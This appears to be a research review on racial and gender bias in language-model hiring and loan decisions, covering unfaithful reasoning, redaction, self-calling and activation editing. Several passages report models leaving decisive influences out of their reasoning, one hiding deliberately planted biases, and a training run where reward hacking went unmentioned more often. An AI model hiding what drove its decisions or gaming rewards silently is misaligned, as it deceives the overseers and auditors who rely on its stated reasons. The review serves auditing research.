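Karvonen and Marks checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned race or gender in the hiring experiment with realistic prompts. They began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which had written a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer. Wherever a model's decisions showed a significant gap, they searched its reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

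Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, was given a prompt that limited the number of interviews. It recommended Black candidates more often than white candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns. Claude did not mention race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

This test included Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, the two applicants with the same résumé. Both explanations praise the engineering degree and military background and criticize the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector experience. Claude concluded that Williams's skills were "transferable" and recommended an interview, but that the same background might not put Baker in the top tier. It also criticized Baker, but not Williams, for not specifying a location. A reader would need to see both explanations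 to notice the uneven treatment.

With no mentions of race in 63 cases, the true mention rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/63), or about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. But the name probably didn't cause all 63 changes, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Where chance changed the decision, Claude was right not to mention race. Each résumé had four versions, one for each combination of race and gender. Gaps of 10 to 11 points in both race and gender could come from only about 25 of the résumés if every change went in the same direction. If the name mattered for only 25 résumés, the upper limit on the mention rate rises to about 11%, which is still low.

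The search could also have missed indirect references to race or gender, such as praise for a candidate's "unique perspective". A keyword search would not find these phrases. GPT-4o might have, but Karvonen and Marks don't report checking its accuracy. A search for mentions also doesn't detect double standards like the comment about Baker's location. An auditor could look for those by sorting the stated concerns into categories, as with comments on student essays.

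Karvonen and Marks also looked inside some models for signs of race and gender that the written reasoning left out. They found hints that models represent these attributes internally while writing, but warn that there were many chances in the analysis to pick out patterns that weren't real.

### How often models omit what influenced them

Researchers had found similar omissions in tests unrelated to hiring, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of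 the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Omission is therefore common, but its rate depends heavily on the model and also varies with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends heavily on how researchers count mentions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, an AI judge decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 53.9% of cases. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched nearly the same cases for words such as "professor" and "expert" and found them in the reasoning about 97% of the time. A model can mention that a professor favors an answer without giving that as its reason for choosing the answer. Word searches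 therefore tend to overcount acknowledgments, which makes the absence of any explicit mention in Claude's 63 cases more convincing.

The companion paper also compares the reasoning a model writes before it answers with the answer the user sees. The results below cover 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
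| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example, with such words appearing in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases but never in its answers. An employer who stores only the final explanation may therefore be discarding the more informative text.

These percentages are approximate, because the models may have made some of the same mistakes without a hint, and words on the search list, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for other reasons. A hint about the right answer is also usually the most conspicuous thing in the prompt, unlike a name on a résumé. The tests show that explanations often omit an influence, but they can't be used to estimate how often a screening model omits race.

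### Searching for biases that models don't mention

Arcuschin and colleagues measured omissions directly in the reasons models gave for hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In their method, a language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, so an auditor doesn't have to guess in advance which ones matter. The method then creates two versions of each application, one that strengthens a proposed attribute and one that weakens or removes it. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its decisions.

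The researchers applied McNemar's test to the pairs with different decisions and corrected for the number of attributes tested. An AI judge then read the explanations for those pairs. If the effect was significant and no more than 30% of the explanations cited the attribute as a factor, the researchers called it an unverbalized bias.

They tested seven models, using résumés from Karvonen and Marks for the hiring decisions. Five models had an unmentioned preference for women in hiring, and five had one for candidates with Black-sounding names. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. The method also found preferences that an auditor might not have thought to test. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 points more often when the application was written formally. The open model QwQ-32B favored candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description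 didn't mention languages.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by telling one Gemma model to favor or disfavor particular attributes. In half the cases it was told to do so openly, and in the other half not to reveal the bias in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The AI judge agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 sampled explanations. When it was wrong, it usually counted an attribute as cited when the human readers had not, so the method probably misses some hidden biases.

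The 30% cutoff excludes other biases. If a model cites race in 40% of the decisions that race changed, the method doesn't report a hidden bias, even though the other 60% of the explanations omit it. The judge also counts a denial that an attribute mattered as a mention of it. This mattered most for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which brought up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Only a comparison of decisions can show whether such a statement is true.

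Mentioning the attribute also explains only part of Grok's good result. The other six models had 30 hidden biases between them, and 27 of these did not count as hidden biases in Grok. Grok mentioned the attribute in 10 of the 27 cases, and in the other 17 the attribute showed no significant effect on its decisions.

### When a penalty changed the reasoning

Training a model to behave better can change what it writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

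*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

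This is only an analogy for an ignore instruction. Google's penalty acted during training, repeatedly updating the model and rewarding it for leaving certain things out. An instruction in a prompt doesn't update or reward the model, and it asks the model to change its decision rather than its wording. Google's run was also small and not part of any model it released. Still, both the penalty and the instruction can affect the model's text and behavior separately.

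The planted biases are more relevant evidence because they came from a prompt. When Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to secretly favor an attribute, its decisions usually changed while its reasoning mostly left the attribute out. A prompt alone can therefore make a model's stated reasons omit an attribute that influenced its decisions. But that prompt explicitly asked for secrecy, so the result doesn't show that asking a model to ignore race has the same effect.

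### Does the instruction change only the explanation?

Instructions to ignore race can change a model's decisions, not only what it writes about race. In the short test cases, they greatly changed the decisions of models that answered only yes or no. In longer prompts where a model explains itself, the instructions could still change only what it writes.

Testing this claim requires decisions and explanations from the same files, both with and without the instruction. The closest experiments each supply only part of this, so they can't confirm the claim or rule it out. Christian and Mazor compared decisions with and without instructions, but they measured the log-odds of a one-word answer, so there were no explanations to compare. Karvonen and Marks collected explanations, but every prompt included an instruction against bias. Claude may have left race out of its reasoning because of the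 instruction, or it may not have mentioned race without it either. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore gender barely changed the scores of Japanese résumés, which fits the first half of the claim, but their comparison of scores doesn't show whether the instruction changed what the models wrote.

An auditor should also count silent changes, where a name changes the decision but the reasoning doesn't mention race, as a share of all pairs rather than of affected decisions. Suppose that without the instruction, a name changes the decision in 100 pairs, and the reasoning mentions race in 40 of them. The instruction then prevents the change in exactly those 40 pairs, perhaps because the model can correct an influence it has put into words. The silent share of affected decisions rises from 60% to 100%, which could be mistaken for the model learning to hide its reasons,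 although the number of silent changes is still 60. In Google's training run, the estimated number of silent shortcuts rose along with their share, so a drop in acknowledged shortcuts doesn't account for the result.

An auditor could show that explanations changed with a fairly small sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mention rate from 20% to 5%, the auditor would need each condition to include about 72 pairs with different decisions. If 12% of pairs get different decisions, that means about 600 pairs with the instruction and 600 without it.

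Showing that decisions did not change is much harder, because it requires an equivalence test. With the same 12% and a limit of two percentage points on the change in the group gap, an auditor would need about 5,100 pairs in each condition. That is twice as many as for a single gap, because both gaps are uncertain. An auditor should also first run a small trial without the instruction. If the model almost never mentions race in that trial, as with GPT-4.1 at 6%, there are few mentions for the instruction to suppress.

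### Tasks that require reasoning

Written reasoning may be a better guide to how a model made its decision when the model can't do the task without it. If a problem takes many steps, some of the work has to appear in the text, where a reader can check it. But a model can screen a résumé with a one-word answer, so its explanation may justify a decision that didn't depend on it. Karvonen and Marks offer this as a possible reason why reasoning failed to reveal the bias in their experiment.

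The argument is plausible, but it doesn't make a model's silence about race good evidence that race played no part in the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still leave out some of the information behind it. The model's stated reason for rejecting Baker may have led to the rejection, but his name could have influenced the reason itself, by making the model treat government experience as a weakness instead of a strength.

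An auditor could test this by giving the model Baker's file with the reasoning it wrote for Williams, changing the name and pronouns, and asking for only the final answer. If the answer changes to yes, the reasoning determines the decision, and the name affects the decision by changing the reasoning. If the answer stays no, the name affects the decision in some other way, or the reasoning has little effect. Lanham and colleagues used related methods, such as cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

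Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make its stated reasons more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without the same reasoning training. The two had the same number of hidden biases in loan decisions, though not the same biases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the way many of these studies interpret omissions, arguing that reasoning can be faithful but incomplete, and so can leave out a hint that influenced the answer. That is a fair defense of reasoning as partial evidence. An employer can check whether an applicant lacks the cloud experience cited in an explanation as missing, and correct the decision if the explanation is wrong. But an incomplete account can't establish that race played no part. An omission also doesn't show that a model is hiding something on purpose. Christian and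 Mazor could approach that question only by letting models see their own blind answers and override them.

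## Removing the attribute instead of asking the model to ignore it

An employer who can't rely on an instruction, or on the reasons a model gives, can try to keep the attribute out of the decision. Researchers have tested three ways to do this. Redaction deletes names and other markers before the model reads the file. Self-calling lets the model send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself. Activation editing changes the numbers inside the model that represent race or gender.

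### Redacting the file

Gaebler and colleagues redacted the 801 teaching applications used in their audit, partly by hand. They removed names, titles, third-person pronouns, colleges and college locations. They also replaced mentions of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, and of ethnic background or appearance with fixed placeholders.

GPT-3.5 then rated the redacted applications, and the researchers compared how often real applicants from each group reached a given rating:

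adverse impact ratio = (share of one group selected) / (share of the comparison group selected)

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares the rates at which groups are selected, and treats a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. If a district interviews 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, for example, the ratio is 75%. With the original files, the groups did about equally well when a rating of 3 out of 5 was enough. When only a 5 counted, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. Redaction changed these ratios relatively little.

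The result suggests that names and pronouns explained little of the disparity between the real groups. GPT-3.5 could no longer see the names, so they can't have caused the disparity that remained. The ratio compares different people, so it also reflects differences in their experience and interviews. The remaining disparity could come from actual differences in qualifications or from other clues to race and gender, and the test can't separate the two.

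The redacted files did contain such clues. Gaebler and colleagues converted each résumé and interview transcript into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict the applicant's race and gender from those numbers. The model predicted both quite accurately from the redacted files, though generally less well than from the originals. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues repeated the test for the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, using a larger model to convert the text. This time redaction made little difference to the accuracy, as reported in the supplemental material.

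Automatic redaction also misses some personal details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which hiring committees should read applications for academic jobs in the Netherlands. On 300 invented CVs, its redaction software removed every e-mail address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. At first it also failed to recognize names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After a repair it removed 96.6% of surnames, leaving about ten CVs with a surname somewhere in the text.

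The leaks probably mattered little in that tool, because swapping the names moved scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number did. But the tool uses a small text-matching model, and a chatbot may respond to names more strongly.

### Proxies that redaction leaves in place

Karvonen and Marks tested a single proxy, the applicant's college. They added one line to anonymized résumés stating that the applicant was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white universities of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. With Meta's company description in the prompt, open models favored the applicants from the historically Black colleges, despite the instructions against bias.

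Software that removes only names and pronouns would leave that line in. A name-substitution audit wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the software would delete both names before the model saw them, so auditors of a redacted system have to vary the proxies instead.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige as well as race. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the preference shrank greatly when they edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other texts.

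Languages and hobbies can be proxies too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models compared each anonymized Singaporean résumé with a version that left out these details. On average, the most favored of eight groups won 6.5 percentage points more of its comparisons than the least favored. Some of that gap is noise, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent across the 18 models, and résumés suggesting a Chinese man ranked first most often. When the researchers changed only the languages listed, the version suggesting a Chinese applicant won most often in all four models tested, although no job required a particular language.

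An employer could delete the list of languages from each résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's background by giving every résumé the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)". They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only a final section about community work, activities and interests. Nine open models had to choose the applicant's background from five options or answer that they couldn't tell. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest.

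The models' ratings barely reflected this knowledge. Any effect shared by the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. So even if race can be predicted from a redacted file, the decisions aren't necessarily biased.

The two studies may disagree because stated languages affect decisions more than hobbies and community work do. But Chen and Xiao's test was also easy for the models to pass, because every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most of the models shortlisted everyone. The proxies would have had more chance to affect decisions about borderline applicants.

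### What deeper redaction costs

An employer could keep deleting words until nothing suggests the applicant's gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried this on résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women of similar experience, education and skills, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The table shows how often a classifier, given one randomly chosen résumé from each group, rated the woman's as more likely to be a woman's, compared with 50% for guessing.

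| Removed so far | Classifier | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple | 85% |
| Names, e-mail addresses and links | Simple | 78% |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Simple | 75% |
| Also hobbies | Simple | 75% |
| The same | Stronger | 82% |
| Also the 10,000 most telling words | Stronger | 72% |
| Also the 40,000 most telling words | Stronger | 54% |

Words that suggested a woman included "ballet" and "wellesley", and those that suggested a man included "scout" and "forklift". The researchers also trained a model to predict which applicants had received a callback. Deleting words did not reduce its accuracy until the gender classifier had fallen to about 70%, but further deletions did, so some of the words that revealed gender were evidently useful for screening.

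The classifier's decline probably overstates how well the deletions worked, because Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain it on the shortened résumés. A retrained classifier might have found other clues. The loss in screening accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the model was predicting employers' past choices, which may have been biased.

For essays, deeper redaction is hardly an option, because a school would have to rewrite the work it wants to grade.

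### Letting the model ask a fresh copy of itself

Redaction normally happens before the model is involved, so someone has to decide in advance what to delete. Christian and Mazor let the model do it. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool called "run_counterfactual_simulation", which sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy sees nothing of the original conversation. The procedure has four steps:

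1. The model reads the full case, including the person's race and gender.
2. It writes a version without them and sends this to the copy.
3. The copy answers.
4. The model reads the copy's answer and gives its own.

Nothing forced the models to use the tool, and they usually didn't. The table shows how often they called it.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender already removed | 1% | 0% |
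| No instruction | 3% | 0% |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% |
| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| What if you didn't know? | 35% | 8% |

The models called the tool almost only when the instruction was about what they should know. The ban on discrimination had practically no effect, perhaps because it doesn't suggest that hiding anything would help.

The models also redacted imperfectly. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either in its prompts to the copy, but a third of those prompts contained "he", "she" or another gendered pronoun. Qwen used gendered pronouns in 78% of its prompts, and stated the person's race in 8% and gender in 16%. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Multiplying the rate at which each model called the copy by the share of calls without gendered pronouns gives a call free of such pronouns in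 about 16% of cases for GPT-4.1 and about 7% for Qwen.

Christian and Mazor therefore tested the effect of a correct redaction separately. They gave each model a conversation in which it appeared to have called the tool with the researchers' own redacted text and received a yes or a no from the copy. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind answers than they were with no instruction, whereas the instructions alone had moved them further away. Neither model showed a significant preference for any group.

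So the models could follow a blind answer when they had one, but they had trouble requesting it and redacting the text properly. A developer could avoid both problems by having software make the call every time and check the text for pronouns first. Newer models may also use such a tool more reliably. But the copy of the model sees the same colleges and hobbies as the original, so self-calling doesn't address proxies that remain in the redacted text.

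The model can still reject the copy's answer. In the experiment with personal disputes, Christian and Mazor hid which side was the user's by calling the two parties by random letters. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's blind answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. They conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly biased toward the user, which may go too far, since the model could have had another reason to disagree with the copy. But unlike written reasoning, the log contains the redacted prompt, the blind answer and the final answer, so a reviewer can find every case where the two answers differ.

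Self-calling adds computing and delay, because each use of the tool requires a call to the copy and another step in which the model reads the result. For a screener that only needs a yes or a no, it's simpler to redact every file and accept the blind answer. Self-calling makes more sense when the model needs the attribute for something else in the same conversation, such as a request for religious accommodation.

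### Editing the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and moving an activation along that direction makes the concept more or less present. If race has such a direction, a developer can set every applicant's activations to the same point along it.

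Karvonen and Marks did this with a method called affine concept editing. For race, it works as follows at each layer.

The researchers first ran Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios through the model and averaged the activations for scenarios about white people (r₊) and for those about Black people (r₋).

Second, they took the difference between the averages and divided each number in it by its usual spread, σ. This keeps numbers that always vary a lot from dominating. They then scaled the result to length 1:

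d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

u = d / |d|

Third, they found the midpoint between the two groups along the direction u, where the dot measures how far a list of numbers extends in that direction:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Finally, while the model read a résumé, they moved each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose activations had only two numbers, both with the same spread, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The direction is then (1, 0) and the midpoint is 2, so the edit sets the first number to 2. Two copies of a résumé with activations (2.8, 5) and (1.3, 5) both become (2, 5), and the model can no longer distinguish them. An applicant at (1.3, 7) becomes (2, 7), which leaves the second number, which might represent experience, unchanged.

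Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together by subtracting a term for each. This moves both exactly to their midpoints only if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, correcting one slightly shifts the other.

Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint worked for some models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero can be far from the model's usual values, while the midpoint lies between two of them.

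### How well the editing worked

The researchers edited four open models and tested them on the realistic prompts, where instructions had left race gaps of up to 11.6 percentage points. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for applicants from historically Black colleges, even though the direction used for the edit came from texts that didn't rely on colleges to signal race. This is an advantage over redaction, which requires someone to identify the college as a proxy for race.

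The edit had side effects, though. The table shows the change in the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of applicants they accepted with Meta's company description.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, points | Yes rate before | Yes rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
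| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Its race gap had been 10.3 points, and no model's gender gap had exceeded 6.8. If the race and gender advantages add up, raising every applicant to the level of the most favored group would have increased overall acceptance by at most (10.3 + 6.8) / 2, or about 8.6 points. The actual increase was 13.5 points, so the edit must also have raised acceptance for some other reason.

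With the bare prompt, where the gaps were already small, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The side effect therefore depends on the prompt, so an employer would have to check it on the prompt it uses. Karvonen and Marks measured gaps and acceptance rates, which don't show whether the edited models' answers moved closer to their blind decisions.

### What an edit can leave behind

The formula fixes an activation's position along only one direction, so any information about race that the model stores elsewhere survives. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows how much can remain after a different kind of edit. On the older open model Llama-2-7B, adding a gender direction to the activations made the model prefer words for the other gender in 92.6% of cases. Yet a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations 99.3%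 of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. A more complex method reduced this to 63.3%, but also lowered the accuracy of recovering the person's profession by 6.7 points.

That edit pushed activations toward one gender, while Karvonen and Marks moved them to a neutral point, so the figures don't apply to their method. The figures do show that a change in a model's output doesn't prove that the information is gone.

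*DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of adjusting activations reduced the average gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices but often increased bias within particular occupations. An auditor should therefore check each occupation separately after an edit.

Karvonen and Marks had more success than earlier researchers. They cite Nguyen and Tan, whose method roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed. Parasurama and Sedoc tested an older, related method that removes gender from the numbers representing individual words. It barely helped, lowering their classifier's rate of correct rankings from 68% to 67%.

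Editing a model to remove an attribute requires access to its weights and to its activations as it runs. An employer can do this with a downloaded open model but not with Claude, Gemini or GPT through an ordinary commercial interface. Each attribute also needs its own labeled examples. Karvonen and Marks covered only race (Black and white applicants) and gender (men and women), so their edit can't be assumed to work for age or disability.

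### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Deleted text can't affect the decision | Missed names, proxies |
| Self-calling | The copy's answer doesn't depend on details left out of its prompt | No call, poor redaction, proxies, overrides |
| Activation editing | Activations have the same position along the edited direction, if directions don't overlap | Information stored elsewhere, side effects on other decisions |

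Redaction has the strongest guarantee and works with any model, so it is the sensible default when the attribute has no bearing on the task. However, its guarantee covers only the deleted words. Activation editing can reach proxies that nobody listed, but an employer has to measure whether it does, because the formula does not guarantee anything about the model's decisions. With an open model, an employer can combine the two, using redaction to remove the explicit signs and the edit to reduce the effect of what remains.

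Redaction also makes it harder to monitor whether results differ between groups. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a system can't check this if it never receives applicants' race or gender. The employer has to keep those details separately and compare them with the results afterward.

### When to add an instruction anyway

An instruction helps most with self-calling, because the models hardly ever used the tool without an instruction. This benefit disappears if software makes the call automatically.

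There is also a case for keeping the instruction when editing a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks included a request to avoid bias in every prompt they gave the edited models, so the gaps below 2.5 points reflect the edit and the instruction together. These results don't show whether the edit would work as well alone.

Some files have to include the attribute, for instance when an applicant asks for an accommodation or describes relevant work with a religious group. In those cases, customers of a commercial model may have no remedy except an instruction, which is easy to add but may have no effect. When Gaebler and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, the model still favored women and minority applicants.

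The case for telling a model to ignore race is weakest when the file is already redacted. The file no longer states the applicant's race, and the instruction may draw attention to the proxies that remain. An employer who wants to include the instruction should first check that it doesn't change decisions for reasons unrelated to the job.

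## What a passed audit does and does not establish

An employer that has chosen redaction, an instruction or both should run a name-substitution audit on the finished system. If the audit finds no meaningful gap, it shows at most that, for the model version, prompt, answer format and set of names tested, the average effect of the names is smaller than a stated limit.

If the 24,024 pairs in the audit by Gao and colleagues are treated as independent, for example, the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's race gap runs from about −0.15 to +0.43 percentage points. The model would therefore pass an equivalence test with a limit of half a percentage point but fail one with a limit of a quarter of a point.

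Changing any of the conditions could change that result. Gao and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, so the result doesn't cover an employer who leaves it on. The limit applies only to the average gap, not to the flip rate. The prompt also didn't tell the model to ignore the protected attribute, so the result doesn't show whether the model would follow such an instruction.

### Whether the model uses the attribute

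A model can treat matched applications alike and still represent the applicant's race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The prompt did not tell the model to ignore race.

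Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favor of the white name and 10 in favor of the Black name. The same calculation as for GPT-5.4-mini rules out a gap of more than about 0.65 points.

The researchers then compared the model's activations at each of its 48 layers. At the end of each prompt, they subtracted the white version's activations from the Black version's and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

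To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the activations of individual files:

v′ = v + α m

Here v is the file's activation at one layer, m is the average difference and α is the multiplier. The experiment started with 32 approved applications with white names. At layers 18 to 24, a multiplier of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval with a multiplier of 10. Differences between two sets of white names, or two sets of Black names, were much smaller and had much less effect.

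Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma keeps information about race that could change its decisions, but suppresses that information's influence. They argue that testing only outputs is therefore insufficient, and propose that regulators also require tests of a model's internals.

The main objection is that the experiment shows what happens when someone amplifies the difference, not what the model normally does with it. A multiplier of 1 would shift the activations for a white applicant's file about as much as changing the name does, and a change of that size produced almost no gap in the matched files. The smallest multiplier in the experiment was 5. The average difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so a multiplier of 40 shifts the activation by about 40% of its size.

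Much of the difference's growth between layers 24 and 46 reflects larger activations overall, because the difference was about 1% of the activations' size at both layers. The multiplier of 10 at layer 46 wasn't necessarily a weaker push than the multiplier of 40 at layer 24, because the difference is much longer at layer 46. The comparisons within one racial group are also an imperfect control, because multiplying a shorter difference by the same number gives a smaller push. A random push of equal length would be better.

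The size of the push can't fully explain the effect, however. Pushing files with Black names equally far toward the white average had much less effect, so direction also mattered. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, pushes had the most effect on files with Black names. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they mostly made the output incoherent.

A model can also ignore an attribute it has detected. A loan officer who infers from a name that an applicant is probably Black, and then decides on the credit score and income alone, has ignored race. Similarly, Chen and Xiao's models could often identify an applicant's background, but that background barely affected the models' ratings. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude from the matched files that Gemma does not use demographic information in its mortgage decisions. They accept that such information may have legitimate uses elsewhere.

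Removing the difference would test normal use more directly than amplifying it. An auditor could do this with the activation editing that Karvonen and Marks used. If the decisions stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction.

The internal difference is a better reason not to assume that a pass on one task will carry over to another. With the Meta prompt, Karvonen and Marks found a race gap of 10.3 points in hiring for Gemma-3 12B, which had passed the mortgage audit. The gap favored Black candidates, whereas in the test of the model's internals, pushing mortgage files toward the Black average had produced denials. Neither that test nor the mortgage audit would have predicted the hiring result.

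### Whether the system is fair to groups

A name swap compares two copies of one file, while actual applicants submit different files. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to actual applicants, using data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all scored by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics.

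These algorithms, which are not language models, assess applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random players. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers usually reject the rest. Since the models use only gameplay, changing an applicant's name could not affect the result, so they would pass any name-substitution audit.

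To look for disparities, Bommasani and colleagues calculated the same adverse impact ratio as Gaebler and colleagues, comparing each group with the one selected most often. The 80% threshold for this ratio is known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 counted as adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant, meaning that z was at least 1.96:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

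In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the share selected across both groups.

The result depends on whether the auditor pools different jobs. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
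|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 for white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 for Black applicants |

The finance job has a clear adverse impact on Black applicants, with z at about 2.9, but the pooled ratio is well above 0.8.

The real data had the same pattern. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, was 0.90, and an earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed positions separately and corrected for the number of tests, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data.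 Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

The vendor had tried to prevent this. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. But a model can meet such a constraint during development and still produce disparities among later applicants. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Bana guessed that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, but said there was no causal evidence.

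About 60% of the applicants in the study did not report their race. The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't separate bias from differences in relevant abilities. Stanford HAI goes too far in concluding that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study doesn't compare the tools' choices with those the same employers would have made without them.

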